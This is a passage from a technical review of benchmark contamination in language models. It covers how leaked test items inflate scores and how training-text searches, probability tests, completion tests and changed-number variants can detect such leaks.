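| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the smallest model's accuracy by 6 points and the largest's by 16. With 144 copies, every model got at least 95% right, so the scores no longer reflected how well a model could answer new questions.

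Each time a text appears in training, the model's parameters shift slightly to make that text more probable. Larger models can store more. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites earlier work in which the number of facts a model could hold grew in proportion to its size.

Model size had a similar effect on translation. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) planted test sentences with their translations in the training data for models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model gained up to about 9 points and the larger one up to 30 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. But for three languages that were almost absent from the rest of the training data, even 100 copies of the test material had no measurable effect. A model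 seems to need some grasp of the material before leaked answers help it.

Seeing a question once in training is sometimes enough to raise a model's score on it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on three benchmarks rose for questions that had appeared once in 100 billion tokens of training text. The effect was weaker in models trained on 500 billion tokens.

### Answers, wording and length

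Leaked questions raise a model's score much more when the answers leak with them. In the translation experiments, adding only the original sentences or only the translations to the training data produced small and inconsistent gains. Adding both in separate places helped more than adding the translations alone, but less than keeping each pair together. When a course posts its problem sheets and solutions as separate files, they leak in much the same way as the separated sentences and translations.

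Many of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, but CFE-Bench requires written answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied written answers in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by adding the 5,000 test problems from MATH, with their solutions, to the training data for models of up to 344 million parameters. Scores barely changed with ten copies or fewer, but jumped to the maximum at around 100 copies.

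Long solutions are harder to recite than short ones. If a model reproduces each token correctly 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested did not follow this simple pattern, because they assigned the correct text higher probability as they got further into it. The sampling method also matters. When tokens were sampled at random in proportion to their probability, instead of always taking the most probable one, some heavily contaminated models scored up to 40 times lower.

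Course problems get less protection from this than their long solutions suggest, because CFE-Bench gives full credit for a remembered final value.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, and the gains disappeared. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions couldn't answer the originals. But reworded MuSR puzzles helped Olmo 3 as much as exact copies. When Spiesberger and colleagues added reworded puzzles to the training data at the rate they estimate for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, scores on unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that were only similar to the puzzles made almost no difference.

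These results may differ because the models had different opportunities to learn. Schaeffer and colleagues' models solved almost none of the MATH problems without help, so they could do little except memorise. Olmo 3 is about 20 times larger than the largest of them, and it trained on step-by-step reasoning that a stronger model had written for each puzzle. That reasoning could have taught it a method as well as an answer. A modern model that trains on reworded course problems with full solutions is more like Olmo 3, so rewording a leaked problem may not remove all the advantage of having trained on it.

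### What later training does

Training on other text can erase much of the gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the contamination experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and seven times the usual amount of text per parameter. Four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19, compared with 16 and 43 points for the model of similar size in the table above. The two models also differed in design and training text, but the extra training is the most likely reason for the smaller gains.

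Part of the forgetting comes from a common setting called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate, which controls the size of a step, and λ is the weight decay, the share of an early update that directly survives T later steps is

w = (1 − γλ)^T

when γ stays constant. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, only 5% of the update is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues used the actual settings of two large models to estimate how much they had forgotten. By the end of training, updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training and the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's had faded to almost nothing. This is a rough guide, since early updates also influence later ones. In the experiments, however, models forgot even faster than the formula predicts.

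Bordt and colleagues also tested this on OLMo-7B. They inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through training, and accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Models forget text less when it recurs during training. A model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, instead of on new text, never lost all of its advantage. All these studies found that early copies had the least effect, but they disagree about which timing has the most. Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found larger gains when copies were spread evenly through training, whereas Wei and colleagues found more memorisation when all the copies were in the last quarter. A homework problem from a single course page is much easier to forget than a famous puzzle like the block problem, which could be on many web pages and come up throughout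 training.

The score gain from contamination can fade during further training and return after later training on clean data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, planted five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short programming problems, near the start of 25 billion tokens of further training. By the end, contaminated and clean models scored about the same. The researchers then trained both on uncontaminated practice problems, and in almost every case the contaminated model scored more than 2 points higher than the clean one. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, a 2-point gap is only about the size of its standard error, so no single result is convincing, but nearly all of them showed the same effect.

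The benchmarks on which the contaminated models had an advantage depended on the type of training. After training on worked examples, they were ahead only on the planted benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller lead on two related benchmarks, GSM-Plus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something more general. The lead on GSM-Plus is weak evidence for this, because GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K problems and remembering the originals could help. The lead on HumanEval is better evidence, because it is a separate set of programming problems.

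Further training doesn't always help a model recall leaked answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained heavily contaminated models on clean MATH problems, the models became worse at predicting the leaked solutions. They seem to have forgotten those solutions faster than they learned to solve new problems.

The largest risk is probably a leak into the last stage of training, since little training follows to dilute it. Using reinforcement learning for that stage gives no protection if the practice problems include the test items. When *BeyondBench* (2025) deliberately trained models on benchmark data, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.2% with reinforcement learning and 57.4% with worked examples.

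### A simple model of recall

Suppose a model could solve a share a of a benchmark's items by itself and recalls the answers to a share q. Assume that recalling an answer is independent of being able to solve the item. The model gets an item right if it can solve it, or if it can't but remembers the answer, so its score s is

s = a + q(1 − a)

If we know s and q, we can work back to the model's own ability:

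a = (s − q) / (1 − q)

The best model on CFE-Bench in February 2026 scored 0.597. If it recalled 20% of the answers, it would have scored (0.597 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 0.50, without recall. Recall would then have added only about 10 points, because the model could have solved about half of the recalled problems anyway. The 20% is hypothetical, as nobody has measured the share of recalled answers for this benchmark.

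The planted-item experiments do allow an estimate of q, because accuracy on unseen questions gives a. In the table above, four copies correspond to a q of 0.10 for the smallest model and 0.32 for the largest. The 1-point gain in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment corresponds to a q of about 0.02 if the model would otherwise have answered half the questions correctly. A q of 0.2 is therefore possible but far from certain for a problem that appeared a few times in a long training run.

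A model may also be more likely to recall answers to problems it could solve anyway, because well-known problems are on more web pages and may be easier to solve. Many recalled answers would then add nothing to the score. In the CFE-Bench example, a would be 0.60 if the model could solve all the recalled problems without recall, and 0.40 if it could solve none of them.

Even a correct value of *a* would not tell us which problems the model can solve. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that try to undo the effects of contamination. A method could leave a model's chance of success too high on half the questions and too low on the other half, yet still get the average right.

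### What a low score still tells us

In this simple model, s can never be lower than a, because q can't be negative. The main defence of exposed test items is that if earlier exposure can only raise scores, an AI model that fails 40% of the problems is unable to solve at least 40% of them, however many answers it has seen. In practice, though, several things can make an AI model fail a problem it could solve.

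**Wrong reference solutions.** A model that solves the problem correctly loses the mark, while one that has memorised the wrong solution gets it.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct, so a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored about 70%. They worked with the developers to correct the program in August 2025.

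CFE-Bench's 16,000-token reasoning limit may have cut some models off before they finished. The limit would lower scores less for a model that remembers the answer and so needs little reasoning.

Earlier exposure can lower a model's score if the model recalls an answer that doesn't fit the new question. Wei and colleagues found this with WinoGrande, which asks what a word in a sentence refers to. Its sentences come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers, such as "Ana lent Beth an umbrella because she had two" and "because she had none". When one sentence of a pair had been in the training data, models did worse on the other than on completely unseen sentences. They also did worse on questions planted in the training data when the test presented them in a different format. A course problem with changed numbers could cause the same kind of mistake if the model gives the answer it remembers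 from the original.

We can add wrong memories to the formula. Suppose a model recalls the right answer to a share q of the items and a wrong answer to a share w, and always trusts its memory:

s = q + (1 − q − w)a

With q = 0.2 and w = 0.1, exposure raises the score of a model that could solve 50% of the items to 55%, but lowers the score of a model that could solve 70% to 69%. Wrong memories lower a better model's score more because it would have solved more of those items without them.

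The leading model missed 181 of the 449 items in CFE-Bench. If about 9% of the items were faulty, as in the GSM8K audit, and the model failed all of them, they would account for 40 failures. Errors by the judge, at the rate its developers measured, would account for about 7 more. That leaves 134 failures, or 30% of the benchmark. Some could be due to the token limit or wrong memories, but most probably weren't. The February score was therefore good evidence that the best models of the time couldn't reliably solve problems like these, even if every item had been in their training data.

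The defence weakens as scores rise. A score of 20% means that ability is at most 20%, apart from the exceptions above, but a score of 95% rules out very little. A model could reach 95% by solving 94% of the items and recalling 20% of the rest, or by solving 50% and recalling 90% of the rest. Faulty items also make up a larger share of failures at high scores.

### Comparing two models

Exposure is a bigger problem for comparisons. Suppose model A could solve 50% of the items by itself and recalls 20% of the answers, while model B could solve 55% and recalls 5%. Their scores are

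A: 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.60

B: 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.57

Model A ranks first, although model B would do better on new problems. Adding more problems from the same source wouldn't correct the ranking, because the error comes from the models' different exposure to the problems, not from chance.

Song and colleagues define a benchmark score's inflation as the difference between the score and the model's ability once contamination is excluded as far as possible. In this example, the inflation is 10 points for A and about 2 for B, so A's score deserves less confidence than B's, even though the two are similar.

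To see when a ranking survives, it helps to look at the share of items a model misses. It misses an item only if it can neither solve it nor recall the answer:

1 − s = (1 − a)(1 − q)

If both models have the same q, the better one still ranks first, but the gap between them shrinks. With q = 0.2, a true difference of 5 points appears as 4. Similar recall across models could explain why scores on the private UNED-ACCESS exam agree closely with scores on MMLU. The better model also ranks first if it recalls more, but the benchmark then usually exaggerates the difference between the two. This case may be common, since larger models tend to be both more capable and better at memorising.

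If the weaker model recalls more, the result depends on how much more. Suppose a rival with score s₂ recalled nothing. The leader, with score s₁, would have exactly the same ability as the rival if it recalled a share

q = (s₁ − s₂) / (1 − s₂)

of the answers. With any more recall than that, it would be the weaker model. The table applies this to the February scores on CFE-Bench, where the leader was Gemini 3.1 Pro with 59.69%.

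| Rival | Score | Recall that would explain the leader's whole advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.46% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.78% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.66% | 23.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.48% | 51.7% |

Recall is very unlikely to explain the lead over Llama 4 Maverick, since the leader would have to recall more than half the answers and Llama none. A 21% or 23% difference in recall would be large but possible, particularly if one developer had licensed an archive that another had not. On these figures, the lead over Gemini 3 Flash is the easiest to explain by recall. But the leader and Gemini 3 Flash both come from Google and probably share much of their training data, so their recall may differ less than it would between models from different companies.

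## Searching training text for test problems

Researchers could estimate recall more easily if they knew which problems each model had trained on. The direct way to find out is to search the training text. An exact search for the whole problem would miss a copy that differed by a single comma, so researchers split the problem into short overlapping pieces and count how many appear in the text.

### Matching short pieces of text

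A program can check whether training text contains a problem such as "A block slides from rest down a frictionless slope from a height of 5 metres. How fast is it moving at the bottom?" It first normalises the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and punctuation. It then divides the problem's 23 words into overlapping pieces of, say, eight words. The first is "a block slides from rest down a frictionless", the next starts one word later, and there are 16 in all. The program looks up each piece in the training text and flags the problem if enough of them, perhaps 80%, appear there.

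The table shows what the program would find if the training text contained one of four pages. It also gives results for 13-word pieces, a common choice since OpenAI used that length for GPT-3.

| Text on the page | 8-word pieces found | 13-word pieces found |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 16 of 16 | 11 of 11 |
| A copy with "m" instead of "metres" | 8 of 16 | 2 of 11 |
| The same problem with a height of 12 metres | 8 of 16 | 1 of 11 |
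| "A sledge starts from rest at the top of an icy hill 5 metres high. Find its speed at the foot." | 0 of 16 | 0 of 11 |

The sledge problem has the same solution and answer, 9.9 metres per second, but no piece matches. A single abbreviation can take a real copy below the 80% threshold. With 8-word pieces, lowering the threshold to 50% would catch that copy but also flag the 12-metre problem, which has a different answer.

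Such choices make results from different searches hard to compare. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of contamination detection, makes this point about two well-known searches that used different piece lengths and normalisation. Heavy normalisation can also make a search miss a short problem entirely. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, removes common words such as "the" before making 13-word pieces. This would leave only about 11 words of the slope problem, too few for a single piece.

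Some developers use a more flexible score. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a program that finds a match of eight tokens and then extends it. Rare sequences count for more than common ones, and a copied question scores higher if its answer also appears. The team removed documents containing 197,149 matches in total, 84.6% of them with MMLU or MMLU-Pro. Contamination affected at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset, which the team calls rare. But that percentage is a poor measure of how much of a benchmark leaked, since all 449 problems in CFE-Bench could fit in one document.

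### Searching the web with Infini-gram mini

Reading terabytes of text for every piece would take too long, so a large search needs an index. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, adapted an index that biologists use to search DNA.

The index is based on an alphabetical list of every ending of the text. For the word "banana", the list is: a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The two endings that start with "ana" are next to each other, and they show that "ana" occurs twice. The same is true of any phrase in any text. The full list would take several times as much space as the text, so the index stores only a sample of the positions, along with the letter that comes before each ending. With those letters, a program can search for a phrase from its last letter to its first, narrowing the range of matching endings at each step. The letters also compress well, because similar endings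 often follow the same letter.

Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one computer. The index is less than half the size of the text. Searching for a 50-character passage in the largest collection took about 1.7 seconds.

For each question, they take a 50-character piece starting at every word, as long as 50 characters remain, and calculate

η = (pieces found at least once) / (all pieces)

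A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or above. The slope problem has 12 such pieces. If the only copy had "m" instead of "metres", five of them would match, and the problem would count as suspicious. The search doesn't normalise the text, so a difference in capitalisation also breaks a match.

The next table shows the percentage of dirty questions among up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark. The Pile is an older training collection. DCLM-baseline contains 17 terabytes of filtered web pages from about a decade of crawls, and each of the other columns covers a single crawl by Common Crawl. The figures for May and June come from the project's public website, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*.

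| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 27.7% for MMLU is close to the 29.1% that Li and colleagues found in Common Crawl using a different method. The website now lists 28.4% for the same collection, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

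The rate for GSM8K rose from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May, then fell to 7.3% in June, and these changes are far too large to be noise of that kind. Perhaps the May crawl picked up a site with a copy of most of the test. A developer who trained on that crawl could have most of GSM8K in the training data, while one who used only the April crawl would have almost none of it. Such a difference in exposure can rank the weaker model first.

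### When a match is not a leaked answer

Xu and colleagues had a language model check whether the dirty questions appeared with their answers. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% had the exact answer nearby and 10.9% had no answer. In the January crawl, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. Most of the GSM8K matches in that crawl came from a dataset with deliberately wrong solutions, which tests whether models can spot mistakes. But the checking model read only 400 characters on each side of a match, so it would miss answers at the end of a long problem sheet, where many instructors put them.

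A match can also come from a source the test writer used. SQuAD, a reading test, had a dirty rate of 40.1% in DCLM-baseline, the highest of the 24 benchmarks. For reading tests, the team searched for the passage, not the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so we would expect to find them on the web even if no questions had leaked. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports the same thing on a smaller scale. Its matches for three benchmarks, including MMLU, came from shared passages, not leaked answers. Course problems could produce such matches too, since two instructors may copy the description of an experiment from the same textbook and ask different questions about it.

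The larger difficulty is that the text searched may not be the text the model trained on. Outsiders usually don't know which crawls a commercial developer used or what it filtered out. Finding a problem in DCLM-baseline proves exposure, but proves contamination only for models trained on that version of the collection. Searching several public collections doesn't always add evidence. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) found that the research papers in two well-known collections were the same files, so every match in one was also in the other.

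*WirelessMathBench-XL* also offers a partial solution. Its program indexes the benchmark instead of the training text, then checks the training text against that small index. One workstation compared 12.9 billion 13-word pieces with 4,027 problems using about 6 gigabytes of memory. A developer could run the program on private data and publish only the number of matches for each problem. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to search everything, but the developer could no longer cite the computing required as a reason not to search.

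### Copies that a search misses

Formulas cause trouble for any search that depends on exact sequences, because the same square root can be a LaTeX command on one page and "sqrt" on another. In CFE-Bench's problem about the block and the puck, the first sentence contains the symbols v₀ and m ≪ M. If a PDF converter garbles both, the longest intact run in that sentence is nine words. Only about half of the problem's 13-word sequences would remain intact, even though a human reader would see the page as an exact copy.

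*WirelessMathBench-XL* normalises LaTeX before searching, which helps when both versions of a problem use LaTeX. This wouldn't help with the Harvard solution to the block problem. That solution has a ball instead of a puck, so a search for the benchmark's wording would probably miss it.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how well standard filters catch reworded test problems. They collected pairs of training and test items that posed the same programming task in different words, then applied the filters that several developers have described. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competition problems. For the short programming problems in MBPP, all the filters combined removed 0.57%. These results somewhat understate what the filters can catch, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and removed many of the easily found copies. But the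 remaining copies are the ones that matter to someone using a filtered dataset.

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes web text translated into 36 languages for training, cites evidence that translated test items can also escape a text search and still raise scores. Its own filter removes a document that matches a test item only if the matching sequence occurs fewer than ten times in the collection, presumably because more frequent sequences are usually stock phrases. A famous homework problem that appears on 50 course pages could therefore stay in the collection.

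Developers also have to know which benchmarks to search for. The *K2-Horizon* team scanned their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they reported results. This protects the scores they reported, but not the results of anyone who later tests the models on the other benchmarks.

A search of public text cannot cover the archives that Chegg has licensed to technology companies. If students have often sent a problem to homework-help sites, finding no match for it on the web is weak evidence that a model never trained on it.

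### Web searches for each problem

A curator who can't search terabytes of text can look up each problem with a search engine. *BenchMarker* automates this by searching for the question and answer together, then asking a language model whether the item appears in the results. To test the method, people looked for 229 items on four search engines. The best combination, Google's search service with GPT-5, matched their findings on 71% of the items. It was right about 86% of the items it flagged, but judging from its overall score, it missed more than 40% of the items people had found. Another search service, Tavily, matched their findings on only 58% of the items, slightly more than the 54% it would have matched by flagging everything.

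Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web with Tavily for 513 MMLU questions in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* They flagged a question if the top five results contained more than 30% of its 8-word sequences and the text of the correct answer. They flagged 13.8%, about half the rate in DCLM-baseline, and regard this as a lower bound. But it could be too high for some subjects, because an answer such as "4" can appear in the results by chance. Their estimate that contamination added 3 to 5 points to scores comes from multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4, not from comparing scores.

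The most relevant example for course problems is *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026). The team took 272 university-level proof problems from sources such as textbooks and qualifying exams, reworded them by hand, and had an AI research agent search for solutions online. They told the agent to ignore problems that were merely similar. It found solutions to 88 problems and none for 126, and the team set aside the other 58 as unclear.

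Models' average scores on the two groups differed by only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is mildly reassuring, but with a sample of this size, the real difference could be several percentage points. The groups may also differ less in exposure than the labels suggest, because a model could have trained on a textbook solution that the agent couldn't find.

As with hosted models, these searches send every question to an outside company, and *BenchMarker*'s queries include the answers as well.

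### Searching by meaning

To find reworded copies, a program can compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The slope and sledge problems should score fairly high even though they share no 8-word piece. But so should the slope problem and its 12-metre version, or a version with friction, which needs a different solution. A high score therefore only identifies candidates, and someone has to check them.

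Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model for that check. Between 60% and 85% of the pairs they sampled above a similarity of 0.8 were real duplicates. They report that about 76% of CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset. A model that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs would find at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems after 100 checks per problem. The team's first model wrongly accepted up to 5.5%, so the result depends heavily on a second model that rechecked the accepted pairs.

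Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight high-end chips and covered only 1% of the data from the first stage of training. Most curators compare their problems with much smaller collections of text. *EternalMath* (2026), a benchmark based on recent mathematical results, drops any problem whose similarity to an item in a public benchmark is above 0.85. This prevents it from repeating a known test item but can't detect a copy of a problem on a course page.

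Gao and colleagues compared CFE-Bench's problems only with one another. This keeps a problem from counting twice in the score but doesn't show whether any of the problems appear in training data.

The team copied the problems from public pages, so a web search would add little evidence about whether they are exposed. It could still show how many other copies exist and whether the answers are next to the questions, both of which affect how much a model is likely to have memorized. To find these copies, the team would need to search for both the instructors' original wording and its own edited version. The same applies to *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of quantum physics questions from public course materials. Its curators edited the problem statements and argue that this reduces contamination, but the edits also make the original pages harder to find with a sequence search.

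## Testing models for signs that they have seen the problems

Outsiders can't search the text that Google or OpenAI trained on, but they can test the finished model for traces of it. Which tests they can use depends on their access to the model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes white-box access, where the researcher has the whole model, grey-box access, where the researcher sees the probability the model assigns to each token, and black-box access, where the researcher sees only the text of the replies. Most closed models are black boxes, which rules out tests based on probabilities.

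### Probability tests

Training on a text makes that text more probable to the model, so a problem that a model predicts unusually well may have been in its training data. Averaging over every token is a crude way to check, because any model can predict most of the words in a physics problem. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only the words that are hard to predict. The program takes the text x of a problem, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and keeps the K% with the lowest probabilities. If E is the set of those tokens, the score is

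Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E

K is usually 20, so the score for a ten-token problem uses the two least probable tokens. Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 2% and 5%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −3.91 and −3.00, and the score is their average, −3.45. A model that had trained on the problem might give the same tokens 30% and 40%, for a score of −1.06. The program flags any problem that scores above a threshold.

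The threshold is the weak point of these tests because a homework problem made of stock phrases can score high even if the model never saw it, and a problem with odd notation can score low even if the model did see it. A high score on the question also doesn't show that the model can produce the answer.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a test called CoDeC that examines a whole set of problems. For each problem x, the program computes the average log-probability of its tokens, L(x). It then puts another problem from the same set in front and computes the average for x again:

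Δ(x) = L(x | another problem) − L(x)

S = (number of problems with Δ(x) < 0) / (number of problems)

The extra problem usually helps a model that hasn't seen the problems before, because it shows their style and notation. It adds little if the model has trained on them, and may disrupt its memory of the exact wording, so Δ is more often negative.

Zawalski and colleagues tried CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It scored a dataset from the training data higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 50% for guessing. Some of CoDeC's advantage may come from the choice of datasets, since the seen ones included research papers and the unseen ones included benchmarks and news. A second experiment avoids this problem. The team trained four models further on a chosen dataset, and that dataset's score rose above 90% every time.

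However, CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular items. For OLMo-7B, the scores of the training datasets rose steeply within about the first 2% of training, before the model had read most of their text. Training a model on some MMLU questions also raised the score for others it had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data.

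CoDeC can show only a limited amount about course problems. A model trained on thousands of other physics problems may get a high score without having seen any of the test items, and such training is legitimate. A model can also score near 50% on a very varied set it has never seen. CFE-Bench covers more than 20 subjects, and an economics problem does little to help a model predict one about circuits.

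Researchers also have to run these tests on the models they are evaluating. For *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 problems from sources that include the California bar exam, Stanford mathematics and statistics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam. They ran Min-K% on LLaMA2-13B and concluded that contamination was negligible because the test flagged only 0.1% of the questions and 0.5% of the reference answers. But LLaMA2-13B was not one of the 34 models they evaluated, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came out in 2023, before Humanity's Last Exam existed, so its training data could not have included that exam's questions. The team couldn't run Min-K% on GPT-5 because they didn't have its token probabilities, but they could have run it on the open models they evaluated, such as Llama 4.

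### Completion tests

A researcher with black-box access can hide part of an item and ask the model to fill it in. Deng and colleagues introduced a popular version in 2024 that hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Even a model that can work out the right answer supposedly can't work out the exact wording of a wrong one, so reproducing it suggests that the model has seen the question. The score is the share of hidden options that the model reproduces.

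For calculations, correctly guessing a hidden answer option is doubtful evidence that a model has seen the question. Suppose the options for the slope problem are 9.9, 98, 3.2 and a hidden one. Someone who has taught mechanics might guess 7.0, which a student gets by leaving out the 2 in √(2gh). A model that knows the common mistakes could make the same guess.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often such guesses succeed. The researchers' program, FLAME, generates new multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each question with the options that came before the hidden one. They used only items with short, numerical or mathematical options, where it is reasonable to ask for an exact match.

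All three models correctly guessed far fewer options on the new questions than on three older benchmarks, as would be expected if they had seen the older ones. But they did guess some options on the new questions, so models can sometimes succeed without having seen a question. How often they do may also vary between benchmarks, because some question writers choose more predictable wrong answers. The comparison is therefore moderate evidence that the models had seen the older benchmarks, but it doesn't show what share of the items they had seen.

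Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models on 513 MMLU questions, hiding either a wrong option or a word in the question, and flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions. They assume that a model that had not seen a question would almost never fill in the hidden text correctly. This makes their results much harder to trust, because a hidden word often follows from the rest of the sentence. Most physics students could complete "A block slides from rest down a ___ slope" with "frictionless".

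DeepSeek-R1's results are also suspicious. It reproduced at least half the words of a hidden option in 76.6% of cases, more than any other model, but never reproduced a whole option or a hidden word exactly. In another part of the study, it got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right, barely above guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the pattern to a distributed form of memory. A simpler explanation is that their program misread the model's replies.

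Comparing models on the same questions gives a better baseline than an assumed rate. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) treats an overlap above 0.4 between the guessed and hidden options as a sign of contamination. Qwen2.5-3B's score on MMLU was 0.41, just above that threshold, but it still looks unusual because several other models scored 0.12 or less.

Long completions are harder to guess. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes OpenAI's finding that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from SWE-bench Verified without searching for them. A curator could test for this in CFE-Bench, which has no answer options to hide, by giving a model the first half of an instructor's solution and asking for the rest. Any correct solution will contain much the same physics, so the signs that a model has seen the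 instructor's version are arbitrary details, such as an unusual symbol or a misprint. This test misses a model that remembers only the final formula.

Another black-box test is to ask the model the same question many times. When Hou and colleagues drew 50 replies per question from a contaminated Llama-2 model, its replies to leaked questions mostly followed the same reasoning as its single most probable reply, while its replies to other questions varied more. But a strong model may also solve an easy problem the same way every time, so similar replies are weak evidence of contamination when the model is good at the subject. Many closed models also hide most of their reasoning, which makes their replies harder to compare.

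### Changed numbers

A curator can also change a problem so that the original answer is wrong. If the block starts from 12 metres instead of 5, its final speed is 15.3 metres per second, and a model that outputs "9.9" has probably memorized the original answer. A model that has memorized answers should do better on the original problems than on the changed versions.

*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its variants from the online homework system at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The system gives students different numbers for the same problem to discourage cheating. A program generates each version with its answer, which avoids much of the checking that new numbers would need. The benchmark has 5,062 problems, each in three versions.

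The team report a model's average accuracy over the three versions and the share of problems it solves in all three. They call the difference the reasoning gap. The table shows four of the 23 models they tested, all from 2024. Scores are in percent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average | All three | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 56.3 | 11.7 |
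| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 49.9 | 10.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 37.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 7.6 |

The team treat a gap of zero as a sign of robust reasoning. But independent errors alone can produce a gap, as with the families of prompts that Kelly and colleagues used. A model that gets each of three versions right 90% of the time would get all three right only 73% of the time (0.9³), a gap of 17 points.

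Slips can also account for o1-mini's figures. Suppose it always solves 52% of the problems, solves another 31% half the time, and never solves the rest. Its average would be about 68%, and it would solve about 56% of the problems in all three versions, matching the table. The real mixture is probably less tidy, but the gap could arise without the model having memorized any of the problems.

A leak can even shrink the gap. If the model with 90% accuracy had memorised the answers to one version, it would average 93% and solve all three versions 81% of the time, so its gap would fall from 17 points to 12. On problems the model rarely solves, the same leak would widen the gap. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on part of one version, the gap rose slightly, from 3.4 points with 5% of that version in the training data to 4.6 points with 20%.

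The scores on the separate versions are more useful for detecting a leak. A model that had memorised version 1 should score higher on it than on the others, but none of the four models in the table does. Most models in the study scored slightly lower on version 1, perhaps because its numbers are a little harder. A curator can allow for such a difference in difficulty by comparing several models.

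Even this comparison won't be useful for long, because all three versions are now public with their answers, and a new model trained on all of them could score equally well on each. The homework system can generate more versions, and the team plan to release some once the leading open models reach the ceiling. A large drop in score from the old versions to the new ones would then be a warning sign that a model had seen the old ones.

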